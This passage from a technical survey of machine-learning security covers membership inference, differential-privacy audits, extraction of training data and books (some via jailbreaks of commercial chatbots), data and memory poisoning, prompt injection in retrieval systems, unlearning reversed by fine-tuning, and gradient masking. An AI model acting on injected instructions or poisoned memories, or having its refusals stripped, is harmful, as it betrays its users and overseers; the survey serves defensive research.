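An attack's *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of members that it labels as members, and its *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of non-members that it wrongly labels as members. Many earlier papers reported accuracy instead, which can hide what matters. An attack that identifies one person in a thousand with certainty and guesses about everyone else has an accuracy of 50.05%. So does an attack that is right 50.05% of the time about everybody, but nobody could act on its answers. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the TPR at a very low FPR. They compared attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers this way:

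| Attack | Accuracy | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on the loss | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Confident guesses about outliers only | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% |

The loss threshold is better than guessing on average because it identifies non-members, whose losses are sometimes very high. Among the 1% of pictures with the lowest losses, where its predictions of membership should be most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time.

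LiRA takes a lot of compute, but developers may not need to run it every time they train a model. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that the attack's success is strongly related to the ratio between a model's test loss and its training loss, which takes little compute to calculate.

### Measuring a privacy guarantee

Membership inference can also test a mathematical promise. A training algorithm is *differentially private* if adding or removing one record hardly changes the probability of any outcome. Let D be a dataset and D′ the same dataset with one more record. For every set S of possible models, the algorithm M must satisfy

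P[M(D′) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D) ∈ S] + δ

and the same with D and D′ exchanged. Here ε is the privacy parameter, not the perturbation budget, and a smaller ε means more privacy. The constant δ is a small allowance for failure, such as 10⁻⁵.

Now let S be all the models for which an attack answers "member". The probability on the left is then the attack's TPR, and the one on the right is its FPR:

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

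A developer can use this bound to limit what any attacker could achieve. With ε = 0.21 and an FPR of 1%, for example, no attack can have a TPR above about 1.2%. An auditor can use it to check a claimed ε. If an attack has a TPR of 0.30 and an FPR of 0.01, and δ is near zero, then e^ε is at least 30 and ε is at least ln 30, or about 3.4, so a claim that ε = 1 would be false.

The inequality is another reason to look at low false-positive rates. If we ignore sampling error, LiRA's TPR of 8.4% at an FPR of 0.1% implies that ε is at least 4.4. An attack with LiRA's accuracy of 63.8% but equal error rates for members and non-members would imply only that ε is at least 0.57.

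Developers usually obtain a differential privacy guarantee with DP-SGD. At each training step, this algorithm limits each example's gradient to a maximum length C, adds the gradients together, and adds random noise proportional to C. The noise hides the influence of any single example, but often makes the model less accurate.

Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, audited a variant called Backpropagation Clipping. Its inventors had trained a classifier to 98.9% accuracy on MNIST digits with a claimed ε of 0.21, outperforming the best earlier methods by a factor of 30. The auditors added one mislabeled digit, with a checkerboard pattern in the corner, to the 60,000 in the training set. They trained 100,000 models on the original set and 100,000 on the enlarged one, then counted how many in each group had a loss below 2.64 on the extra digit.

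Of the models trained on the extra digit, 4,922 were below the threshold, compared with 174 of the others. At the claimed ε of 0.21, 174 false positives in 100,000 would have allowed only about 216 true positives. After allowing very cautiously for chance, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that ε was above 2.79. They had chosen the digit and the threshold in preliminary runs and discarded those models, so the choice could not bias the result. They estimate that training 1,000 models, which takes about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence.

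The fault was in the code, which averaged the loss over a batch of 4,096 examples and so divided each example's gradient by 4,096 before limiting its length. The code then divided by 4,096 again when calculating how much noise to add, which made the noise 4,096 times too small. The inventors accepted the finding and began correcting the code. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two similar mistakes in other software, and *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) describes another audit method that catches this kind of error.

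An audit, like any attack, can refute a guarantee but not confirm it, and its result depends partly on the statistical analysis. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) reports an audit of a faulty implementation with a claimed ε of 1.27. Standard analyses gave estimates of no more than 10, which might suggest some remaining privacy, but a sharper analysis showed that ε was above 35. When the implementation is correct, audits can come fairly close to the theoretical value. *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 2024) reports measured values of 7.21 on MNIST and 6.95 on CIFAR-10 for models with a theoretical ε of 10, using 1,000 training records. On the full datasets, the values were only 6.48 and 4.96.

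A black-box audit also cannot locate a fault, as *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) points out, so somebody still has to read the code. Researchers who read the code of Opacus, Meta's library for private training, found that recent versions contain a variant of DP-SGD whose guarantee can be weaker than the standard one (*Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, 2026).

### Do membership tests work on language models?

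Few people can afford to pretrain one large language model, let alone hundreds, so researchers devised attacks that query only the target model. One uses the model's loss on a passage. Another, zlib, compares the loss with the passage's compressed size to account for repetitive text. Min-K% considers only the tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probabilities, since a passage from the training data should contain few very unlikely tokens.

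Testing these attacks requires texts that were in the training data (members) and texts that were not (non-members). Developers seldom publish their data, so researchers have often used older texts as members and texts written after the model was trained as non-members. In the WikiMIA collection, the members are Wikipedia pages about events before 2017, and the non-members are pages about events from 2023 onwards.

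Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed that a classifier can tell these two groups apart without querying a model. A classifier based only on which words occurred in a text identified 94.7% of WikiMIA's members at an FPR of 5%, while the best published attack on a model had identified 43.2%. Blind classifiers also beat the published attacks on seven other datasets. In one, members and non-members were scientific articles posted only a month apart, but GPT-4 had come out in the second month, and articles from that month were about 25 times more likely to mention it.

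Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, found strong differences between members (texts the model trained on) and non-members in six datasets. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) describes a more direct check, which used older Wikipedia articles as the supposed members and newer ones as the non-members, though the model had trained on neither. The attack still separated the two sets, so it was detecting when the articles were written, not whether the model had trained on them.

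These results discredit most of the early evidence that the attacks worked, but they do not show that models retain no trace of their pretraining data. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests that attacks fail because a model is usually trained on each text only once, among a huge number of others, and because members and non-members share so many phrases that the distinction between them is unclear.

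Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested whether a stronger attack would do better. They pretrained over 4,000 models, with up to a billion parameters each, and ran LiRA. They measured its success by the AUC, the chance that an attack scores a random member above a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5. LiRA clearly beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 when each model trained on its data once, as is common in large training runs. Training one small model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

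The best evidence comes from a randomised experiment. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated a late training stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open model whose developer has published the training data and its order. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, matched by source, length and how predictable they already were to the model, and added one document from each pair, chosen at random, to the training data. The control was the developer's own run, which was identical except that it lacked the added documents.

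The table covers 4,832 pairs in which both documents were new to the model and one was inserted once. The last column shows how many pairs are needed for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection, at the usual 5% significance level.

| What the attacker compares the target with | AUC for one document | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (best of the cheap attacks) | 0.566 | not given |
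| The published model from before this stage | 0.603 | 87 |
| A model trained on the original data in another order | 0.745 | 14 |
| The same model without the insertions | 0.767 | 13 |

Even with the ideal comparison, which no real attacker has, the attack caught only 3.8% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. If 0.2% of the suspected documents were members, more than 99% of its flags would be false alarms. Repeated documents were much easier to catch. The attack caught 79% of scientific papers inserted eight times, although this figure is rough because it rests on about 100 pairs. Short Stack Exchange posts were also easier to catch. The attack caught 52% of them after a single insertion when the threshold was set for those posts alone.

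Banaei and colleagues also found that scientific papers they had not inserted became more predictable, because the model had trained on similar papers. This effect of topic was almost twice as large as the additional effect of inserting a paper (a reduction in loss of 0.042 per token, against 0.023). Comparing the inserted papers with unrelated texts would therefore have measured mostly the effect of topic.

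Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, report somewhat better results for attacks that need little compute. They matched members and non-members by vocabulary and, where possible, by date and quality. The best attack that needed no labelled examples, zlib, had an average AUC of 0.68. But they did not match texts by difficulty, so part of this success may not be due to membership. When they deliberately mismatched the two groups, AUCs changed by up to 0.42.

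Membership tests on pretraining data can therefore work, but mainly for collections of texts, and only with closely matched texts for comparison. A publisher who wants to know whether a model trained on a single article will rarely get a reliable answer.

### Recovering the text itself

An *extraction* attack makes a model reproduce its training data. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested how much of this data an attacker could recover without already having it. They prompted nine open models with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia and generated a billion tokens from each. They counted an output only if at least 50 consecutive tokens appeared word for word in the training data. They chose this limit by looking for overlaps between existing datasets and news articles written later. Apart from direct quotations,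 they found none longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that number to be safe.

Between 0.16% and 1.44% of the output was memorised by this standard. Nasr and colleagues recovered between 365,000 and 2.9 million different 50-token sequences per model, whereas an earlier attack on GPT-2 had confirmed only about 600. Most of the difference arose because they could check output against the training data automatically, while the earlier team had to search the web by hand.

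ChatGPT at first seemed to reveal almost no training data. The team then found a way to make it stop answering like a chatbot, and it produced training data 150 times as often. With $200 worth of queries, the team extracted more than 10,000 examples, which they verified against nine terabytes of web text. Fine-tuning had made the memorised text harder to extract but had not removed it. The attack was specific to that model. The team gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing.

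In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) later measured how much of particular books models had memorised. They took passages of 100 tokens and computed the probability that a model given the first 50 would continue with exactly the next 50. This is the product of 50 separate probabilities, so it is tiny unless each one is close to 100%. Even at 90% per token, it is only about 0.5%. They counted a passage as extracted if the probability was at least 0.1%, and started a new passage every ten characters through each book.

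In a test of 14 open models on 200 books, most models had memorised little of most books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost completely, including George Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. Given the first few words of the Harry Potter novel, it generated a nearly perfect copy of the whole book.

Commercial chatbots have more safeguards. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract the same novel from four of them in August and September 2025. Counting only long, nearly exact passages, they recovered 95.8% of it from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They needed a jailbreak for the Claude and GPT models, but not for the other two. These figures do not rank the models, because they come from the most successful runs, which used different settings.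 Most experiments with the 11 in-copyright books recovered 10% or less. All four models now have successors, whose figures may differ.

Exact matching can miss memorised text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) gives an example in which a model had no chance of reproducing a passage exactly under the sampling settings used, but an 86% chance of reproducing it with at most five small edits.

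Short matches create the opposite problem, because a good model can guess common phrases. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B with 5,000 newer ones. When the model had to produce 10 tokens, it correctly completed 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.84% of the newer ones, which it could not have memorised. Roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was therefore predictable text. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

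The same comparison can reveal memorised text that no attacker could realistically obtain. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on *The Da Vinci Code*, using a newer novel by the same author to find out how probable unmemorised passages can be. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of the older book, but only 12.3% of the book would appear word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. An attacker sending a thousand queries a second would need nearly seven times the age of the universe to extract a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹.

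How researchers count matches matters in practice because lawyers cite these studies in copyright cases. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, tested on 81 books, reproduced up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that this figure counts matches of only five words, gathered from about 100 times as much generated text as the book contains. The prompts also included detailed summaries that may have given away some of the wording, and the researchers did not run the same test on books the models had never seen. Cooper accepts that the experiments also produced genuine copies hundreds of words long, and that fine-tuning can expose memorised text. The objection to the 85–90% figure is convincing, since the Wikipedia comparison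 found many false positives even with matches of 10 tokens. Without a control test on unseen books, it is not possible to tell how far the true figure is below 90%.

### Copying the model

Queries can also reveal the model itself. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) defines *model extraction* as using a limited number of queries to replicate a proprietary model. If a linear classifier returns its confidence p, an attacker can solve for its parameters with algebra. Since log(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b, each query gives one equation for the unknown weights w and constant b, and n + 1 suitable queries determine all the parameters of a model with n weights. A spam filter with 290,000 word weights would take 290,001 queries. Large neural networks have no such simple solution, so the attacker usually trains a new model on the target's answers. The copy may behave much like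 the original even if its parameters are different, and the attacker can then use it as the substitute in a transfer attack.

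## How the attack surfaces of training and inference differ

Attacks on training change the model itself, whereas attacks at inference, including those that steal a copy of the model, leave it unchanged. Most of the practical differences between the two phases follow from this.

| | Attack on training | Attack at inference |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker must reach | training data, training software or the parameters | an input, or something the model will read |
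| When the effect appears | after training, sometimes only with a trigger | at once |
| How many users it affects | potentially all of them | usually one |
| How long it lasts | until the developer replaces or retrains the model | until the input is gone, though the weakness remains |
| How people notice it | checks on the data, tests and scans of the finished model | records of inputs and outputs |
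| How the developer repairs it | find the poison and retrain | filter the input, or retrain to remove the weakness |

Anyone who can use a model can choose its input, and many privacy attacks require nothing more. An outsider who wants to add content to the training data needs money to buy expired domains, or has to post web comments and hope they are included, since few are. An attacker who plants a backdoor usually also has to get the trigger into a later input.

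A jailbreak works or fails within seconds, so the attacker can adjust it and try again. Poisoned training data has no effect until the developer has trained and deployed the model, which can take months. Vassilev and colleagues note that even attacks meant to disrupt a service typically take effect at deployment, whichever phase they start in.

One poisoned model can affect everyone who uses it, including companies that fine-tune it for their own products. A backdoor may be narrower, like the one Hu and colleagues tied to a single company's file paths. A jailbreak affects one conversation, but a prompt injection on a popular web page can reach many users.

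An altered input affects only the model's response to that input, but the weakness it exploits is in the model's parameters and remains until they change. For example, human players learned a strategy from a program that attacked the Go program KataGo, and they could keep using it to beat KataGo.

A developer who logs queries can look up the one that caused a failure at inference, although queries for membership inference may look like ordinary use. Poisoned training data is harder to trace, because the developer has to connect a strange output to a few documents among billions, and may see no strange outputs at all. Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents did as well on standard benchmarks as a clean agent.

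A filter can quickly stop a known input attack, but it doesn't remove the weakness behind it. Removing the weakness takes more training, and adversarial training usually removes only part of it. After poisoning, the developer has to find the poisoned data and retrain without it, or train further on clean data and hope that this overwrites the behaviour the poison caused. None of these repairs can undo a privacy attack, because the attacker already has the information.

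### The cost of an experiment

Researchers can run thousands of input attacks on one trained model, but they need another training run to test each new kind or amount of poison. Training on a token takes roughly three times as much computation as reading one, because training also calculates the gradient. The largest models in Souly and colleagues' 72-model experiment were each trained on 260 billion tokens. The computation used to train one could instead run the finished model on about 780 billion tokens, or 780 million attack attempts of 1,000 tokens each.

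Smaller experiments also differ greatly in how many training runs they need. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, trained a language model in eight different ways and saved it at eight points each time. They added one model published by others and ran 11 attacks on all 65, so eight training runs gave them 715 combinations of model and attack. Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025), in *Amulet*, needed at least 110 training runs to study a single backdoor trigger in one three-billion-parameter model, which they fine-tuned to tell positive from negative film reviews. They varied the amount of poisoned data and the defence, and repeated each set-up five times.

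The repetitions were necessary because, with six poisoned reviews among 67,349, the attack success rate averaged 19% but ranged from 2% to 34% across the five runs.

To save compute, researchers optimise poisoned data with approximations such as gradient matching, train small models, or fine-tune instead of pretraining. Each shortcut leaves some doubt about whether the result would hold for a leading model.

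As a result, researchers have explored attacks on inputs much more thoroughly than attacks on training. They have attacked leading commercial models through their inputs, making hundreds of attempts per task. The Gaperon models and the models in the 72-model experiment, which had backdoors inserted during pretraining, have at most 24 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models in use.

Failed poisoning attacks are also weak evidence of safety, because researchers can test only a few designs. Hu and colleagues wrote their poisoned data both as conversations and as ordinary prose. If they had used only conversations, they would have concluded that their file-path backdoor hardly works.

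Real attackers face the same expense, and outsiders usually can't test poisoned data on the model they are targeting, but they can test it on smaller models. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size they tested, which suggests that tests on smaller models can be informative, at least for simple behaviours.

Attacks at inference usually take less compute to study than attacks on training, with some exceptions. Membership inference takes place at inference, but Hayes and colleagues had to pretrain over 4,000 models to test it properly.

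### Retrieval stores and agent memory

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that "poisoning" means different things at different stages: changes to pretraining data, fine-tuning data, retrieval stores, tool descriptions, agent memory, evaluation benchmarks or monitoring logs. Only the first two change the model's parameters. A poisoned benchmark misleads the developer about the model. Poisoned retrieval stores and memories act at inference, but they can last as long as poison in the training data.

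*Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (Apurba, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested a system in which a language model classifies network traffic by comparing it with similar past records. The simulated attacker added records of real attacks but labeled them "benign". Only the label was false, so these records ranked high whenever a similar attack came in.

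The main defence compares the embedding of each record with the average embedding of every class. Let d₁ be the record's distance from the class on its label and d₂ its distance from the nearest class. A record that is nearest to some other class gets a penalty of about

(d₁ − d₂) / d₁

A record labelled "benign" that is 8 units from the benign average and 2 from an attack class gets a penalty of 0.75. The system subtracts 0.3 times this penalty from the record's retrieval score, so the record is less likely to be included in the model's input.

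With this check and two others, the system did as well with 1% of the store poisoned as it did without an attack. That counts as 1.0 on a recovery scale, and the score fell to 0.57 at 30% poison. But the system was a poor detector even without an attack. It scored 0.27 on a 0-to-1 measure that combines missed and false detections, while a standard classifier scored 0.68 on the same traffic. Apurba and colleagues also designed the check for this particular attack.

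Instructions hidden in a record changed the model's answer in 35–55% of cases when the system retrieved one record, but in 0.6–2.4% when it retrieved several.

An agent's memory is a store that the agent writes itself. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) divides an attack on it into three steps. The agent has to save the malicious content, retrieve it in a later session, and act on it. The chance of success is therefore

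P(saved) · P(retrieved, if saved) · P(acted on, if retrieved)

If each of an attack's three steps succeeds half the time, the whole attack succeeds 12.5% of the time. Measuring the steps separately shows a developer where an attack fails and where a defence would help.

Whether a poisoned memory is retrieved depends heavily on the topic. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), a memory system retrieved poisoned memories for 90–95% of later queries close to the attacker's goal, but for only 3–8% of unrelated ones. A poisoned memory is therefore somewhat like a backdoor triggered by a topic. Even for related queries, its effect depended on the model, with a rate of 42% for GPT-5.4 and 85% for DeepSeek-v4.

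Some agents skip the retrieval step. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) compares Hermes, which loads its saved memories at the start of every session, with OpenClaw, which looks them up only when the model calls a search tool. Hermes was much more vulnerable, but it also saves new memories more readily, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from automatic loading. In both agents, an instruction saved in one session could influence later ones without further action by the attacker.

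Filling an agent's memory with relevant, correct examples before an attack offers some protection. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), doing so cut the injection success rate for GPT-4o-mini to 25%. A Llama model still accepted malicious memories but never acted on them. Testing a new agent with an empty memory may therefore overstate the danger to one that has been in use for months. The paper also reports that attacks were more successful when the agent retrieved ten memories at a time instead of three.

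Tests with ready-made attacks may understate how vulnerable memory systems are. *MemoryDojo* (2026) compared memory systems over many sessions and found that all of them were vulnerable. Tailoring the poison to the memory system raised attack success by about 2% to 31%.

Developers who search for an attacker's original words may not find the malicious memory they need to delete, because agents often summarise or rewrite what they save.

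### Models that keep learning

Attackers who poison a model during training normally lack quick feedback, but they get it if the model keeps learning while in use. One example is federated learning, in which many phones or hospitals train a shared model on their own data and send only the resulting parameter changes to a server. The server averages these changes and sends the new model back. According to Vassilev and colleagues, direct attacks on the parameters are most common in federated learning and in the software supply chain.

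If the server averages changes from 100 participants and the honest changes roughly cancel out, a malicious participant can move the shared parameters by about d by sending a change of 100d. The server can reject changes above a certain size, but the attacker can then send smaller ones over many rounds and check the shared model after each. The server can't filter the training data because it never sees any.

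### Software and random numbers

Developers also depend on software that other people wrote. Vassilev and colleagues list control of source code among an attacker's possible capabilities, and one of their examples is the random number generator. Generators in machine learning software usually compute a long, random-looking sequence from a number called the seed. Anyone who knows the seed and the algorithm can reproduce the whole sequence.

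*One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) catalogues where training uses random numbers and what an attacker could gain by controlling them.

| Use of random numbers | Possible result of an attack |
|---|---|
| Choosing the order of training examples | lower accuracy, slower training or a backdoor |
| Varying training pictures, for example by cropping | a backdoor that leaves overall accuracy intact |
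| Setting the initial parameters | poor learning or none |
| Switching off parts of the network during training | neglect of certain classes |
| Adding noise for differential privacy | reconstruction of private training data |
| Adding noise to certify robustness | a false certificate |

The attack in the first row is perhaps the most surprising, because it can work when every training example is genuine and correctly labelled, so inspecting the data does not reveal it. Each training step uses a small batch of examples, which determines the direction of the step. An attacker who chooses the batches can pick ones that together push the parameters in nearly the same direction as poisoned examples would.

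Prabhu and colleagues found that some popular frameworks seed their random number generators with a fixed piece of text or the system time, and that some implement differential privacy with generators that are not secure enough for cryptography. If a program uses the time in whole seconds as its seed, someone who knows the day on which training began has only 86,400 seeds to try. They could then use the right seed to recompute the noise that was supposed to hide private data and subtract it.

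Their tool, RNGGuard, searches a library's source code for calls to random functions and replaces the insecure ones, which slows the program moderately. It can also run statistical tests on the random numbers during training, which slows it more. These tests can catch numbers with the wrong distribution, but not correctly distributed numbers that an attacker knows in advance. The tampered numbers in Goldwasser and colleagues' second backdoor would pass any efficient test.

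### Tampering with released weights

Anyone who downloads a model's parameters can continue its training. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* that light fine-tuning can weaken or remove a model's refusals, and that the provider's terms of service and usage logs do not apply to a downloaded copy. Researchers also fine-tune these models to find out whether safety training removed a capability or only hid it.

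Che and colleagues tested *unlearning*, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model, to remove biological knowledge that could be misused, and measured the result with multiple-choice questions. They then tried to recover the knowledge with eleven attacks. Five changed only the input, and six tampered with the model by changing its parameters or its internal activations, the numbers that pass between layers as it computes an answer. The table shows the share of correct answers for the original model and four of the methods, where guessing would give about 25%.

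| Unlearning method | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Representation rerouting appeared to have removed nearly all of the knowledge when models were tested only with input attacks, but fine-tuning restored most of it within 16 training steps, using at most 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 percentage points. Some of the fine-tuning examples were biology papers, but this is far too little training to teach a model the subject, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the parameters. TAR resisted fine-tuning best, but its models had difficulty producing fluent text and would have been of little use.

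These results matter directly for open models. For a closed model, whose users can't change the parameters, tampering is useful mainly if it predicts input attacks that nobody has tried yet. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of the five input attacks. As a stricter test, team members affiliated with the UK AI Security Institute ran an input attack that the rest of the team couldn't access. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models.

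A developer can therefore use fine-tuning as a stress test that usually overestimates what an input attack can do, though the exceptions mean it doesn't guarantee an upper bound. The overestimate can be large. With representation rerouting, fine-tuning recovered 40 points, while the best input attack recovered two. Milder tampering was better for ranking models by vulnerability. The success rates of pruning, which deletes some of the parameters, and of fine-tuning on unrelated text both correlated with those of input attacks, including the one kept secret from most of the team. Adding tampering results to a statistical model that predicted the success of the worst input attack raised the correlation between predicted and true values from 0.77 to 0.83.

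The evidence is narrower than the number of models suggests, because all 65 descend from one original and most are snapshots from the same eight training runs. Che and colleagues repeated the comparison with jailbreaks on nine published versions of the model, eight of which had extra training to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning again tended to succeed more than input attacks. The success of one was not clearly correlated with the success of the other, but nine models are too few to show whether a correlation exists.

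### When one defence changes another risk

Most studies attack a model in one way and defend it against that attack. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, measured two risks on the same classifiers. They trained networks to resist adversarial examples and then tested how well an attacker could tell which pictures had been in the training set. Their measure, the membership advantage, is

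2 · (accuracy of the membership attack − 50%)

so guessing scores 0% and perfect knowledge 100%. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy at the budget used in training (8/255 for the ordinary network).

| Training | Robust accuracy, training pictures | Robust accuracy, new pictures | Membership advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 0% | 14.9% |
| Adversarial, budget 2/255 | 99.99% | 82.2% | 33.1% |
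| Adversarial, budget 4/255 | 99.9% | 70.0% | 44.9% |
| Adversarial, budget 8/255 | 96.1% | 46.6% | 51.3% |

The robust networks resisted changes to their training pictures much better than changes to new ones. An attacker can exploit this gap by altering a picture slightly and checking how confident the network remains. All six defences that Song and colleagues tested, three of which came with proofs of robustness, increased the leakage. But membership advantage is based on average accuracy, so it doesn't show how many people an attacker could identify with confidence.

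In *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks*, Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) conjecture that overfitting and memorisation explain how a defence against one risk changes another. Song and colleagues' results fit this conjecture, since the networks with the largest gap in performance between training pictures and new ones leaked the most information.

It is less clear whether adversarial training also makes training images easier to reconstruct. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) used the parameters of face classifiers and an image generator to search for faces that a classifier assigns to a particular person in its training data. A second network then checks whether the generated face actually resembles that person. Smith and colleagues scored the same faces with two such networks, one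 trained ordinarily and one trained adversarially.

| Face classifier under attack | Success, ordinary judge | Success, adversarially trained judge |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.3% | 46.3% |
| Adversarial training | 67.6% | 93.4% |
| Stronger adversarial training | 43.0% | 90.1% |

The first judge's scores suggest that adversarial training protects the people in the data, while the second's suggest that it exposes them. Smith and colleagues treat neither judge as ground truth, because each gave higher scores to faces from classifiers trained like itself. People would have to look at the faces to settle the question.

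They also found that earlier tests of privacy defences had used attacks that were too weak. Changing the attack's loss function and making its initial steps ten times larger multiplied its success rate by 1.16 to 6.59 for nearly every model in one set of tests. One defence, NegLS, had seemed to limit the success rate to 10.5%, but the adapted attack reached 69.2%. A classifier's robustness to adversarial examples became a better predictor of how much it leaked when the tests used the adapted attacks and the adversarially trained judge. The fit rose from 0.60 to 0.74, where 1 is perfect.

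One possible reason is that robust classifiers rely on features people can see, such as the shape of the eyes and mouth, which an attacker needs to draw a recognisable face. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) introduces a training method that deliberately makes a classifier less robust. Even the adapted attacks succeeded on only 5.8% of faces from such a classifier. Smith and colleagues leave open whether any practical defence can reduce reconstruction without making a classifier easier to fool.

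One attack can also make another easier or harder. Wang and Luan cite studies in which poisoning made a model more vulnerable to membership inference, and one in which a backdoor made a model harder to copy.

A privacy defence can also give some protection against poisoning. Waheed and colleagues trained their film review classifier with DP-SGD, the usual way to obtain differential privacy. They compared DP-SGD with ONION, a filter that uses a language model to detect out-of-place words and deletes them from both the training data and the inputs at inference. The table shows the attack success rate, which here is the share of reviews containing the trigger to which the classifier assigned the attacker's label.

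| Poisoned reviews | No defence | DP-SGD (ε = 1) | ONION |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17–19% | 1.3% | 7.9% |
| 67 | 98–99% | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 50.2% | 8.1% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 98.6% | 8.3% |

Private training looked like an excellent defence against backdoors with 67 poisoned reviews but useless with 3,367, so testing only one of those levels would have been misleading. ONION worked equally well at every level because it removed the trigger from every input, so it did not matter how thoroughly the model had learned the trigger. However, the trigger was a meaningless string, and this kind of filter would probably miss one that reads naturally. ONION reduced accuracy on ordinary reviews by about two points, and private training at this setting reduced it by five to eight.

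The mathematical guarantee of differential privacy covers far fewer poisoned reviews than the table might suggest. For k of them, and ignoring the small constant δ, it says only that

P(attack works) ≤ e^(kε) · P(attack works without the poison)

where ε is the privacy parameter. Suppose that a reviewer's text with the trigger would get the attacker's label 1% of the time anyway. With ε = 1, the limit is 55% for four poisoned reviews, and for five it is above 100% and therefore empty. The protection against 67 was an experimental result for one simple attack, and poison designed with DP-SGD in mind might need fewer reviews to succeed.

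## Telling a robust model from a weak attack

When an attack fails, as the simple poisoning attack did against private training, either the model is robust or the attack is weak. The measured accuracy looks the same in both cases. Some defences make the two cases harder to tell apart because they stop the attacker's search from working without removing the harmful inputs.

### A gradient of zero

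Take a classifier with two inputs that computes the score

s = 2x₁ − x₂

and answers "cat" if s is positive and "dog" otherwise. For the input (0.3, 0.5), the score is 0.1, so the answer is "cat". An attacker who may change each input by ε = 0.1 can lower x₁ to 0.2 and raise x₂ to 0.6. The score becomes −0.2 and the answer "dog". The fast gradient sign method finds this change in one step, because the gradient of s is (2, −1).

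Now suppose the developer makes the classifier round its score to three decimal places. A very small change to the input no longer changes the score, so the computed gradient is (0, 0). The sign of zero is zero, so the attack returns the original input. A developer who tested the classifier this way would see no loss of accuracy, although the classifier still mistakes (0.2, 0.6) for a dog.

This is *gradient masking*, in which the gradient becomes useless to the attacker but the adversarial example still exists. The attacker can easily get round it here. Raising x₁ by 0.05 raises the rounded score from 0.100 to 0.200, so two queries reveal the slope. The attacker could also delete the rounding step from a private copy of the model.

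In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) use fine rounding to explain why a black-box attack can beat one that uses gradients. They also found a published defence that masked its gradients by accident because it computed log(exp(y)), which equals y mathematically but gives unstable gradients on a computer. Removing this step broke the defence.

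An attack can also fail because it maximises the wrong quantity. Suppose there are three classes, and one altered picture leaves the right class at 34% and the others at 33% each. The model still classifies it correctly, with a loss of −log 0.34 ≈ 1.08. Another altered picture gives the right class 45% and a wrong one 55%, so the model misclassifies it, but the loss is only 0.80. An attacker who maximises the loss will choose the first picture and fail. It is better to maximise the highest wrong score minus the right one.

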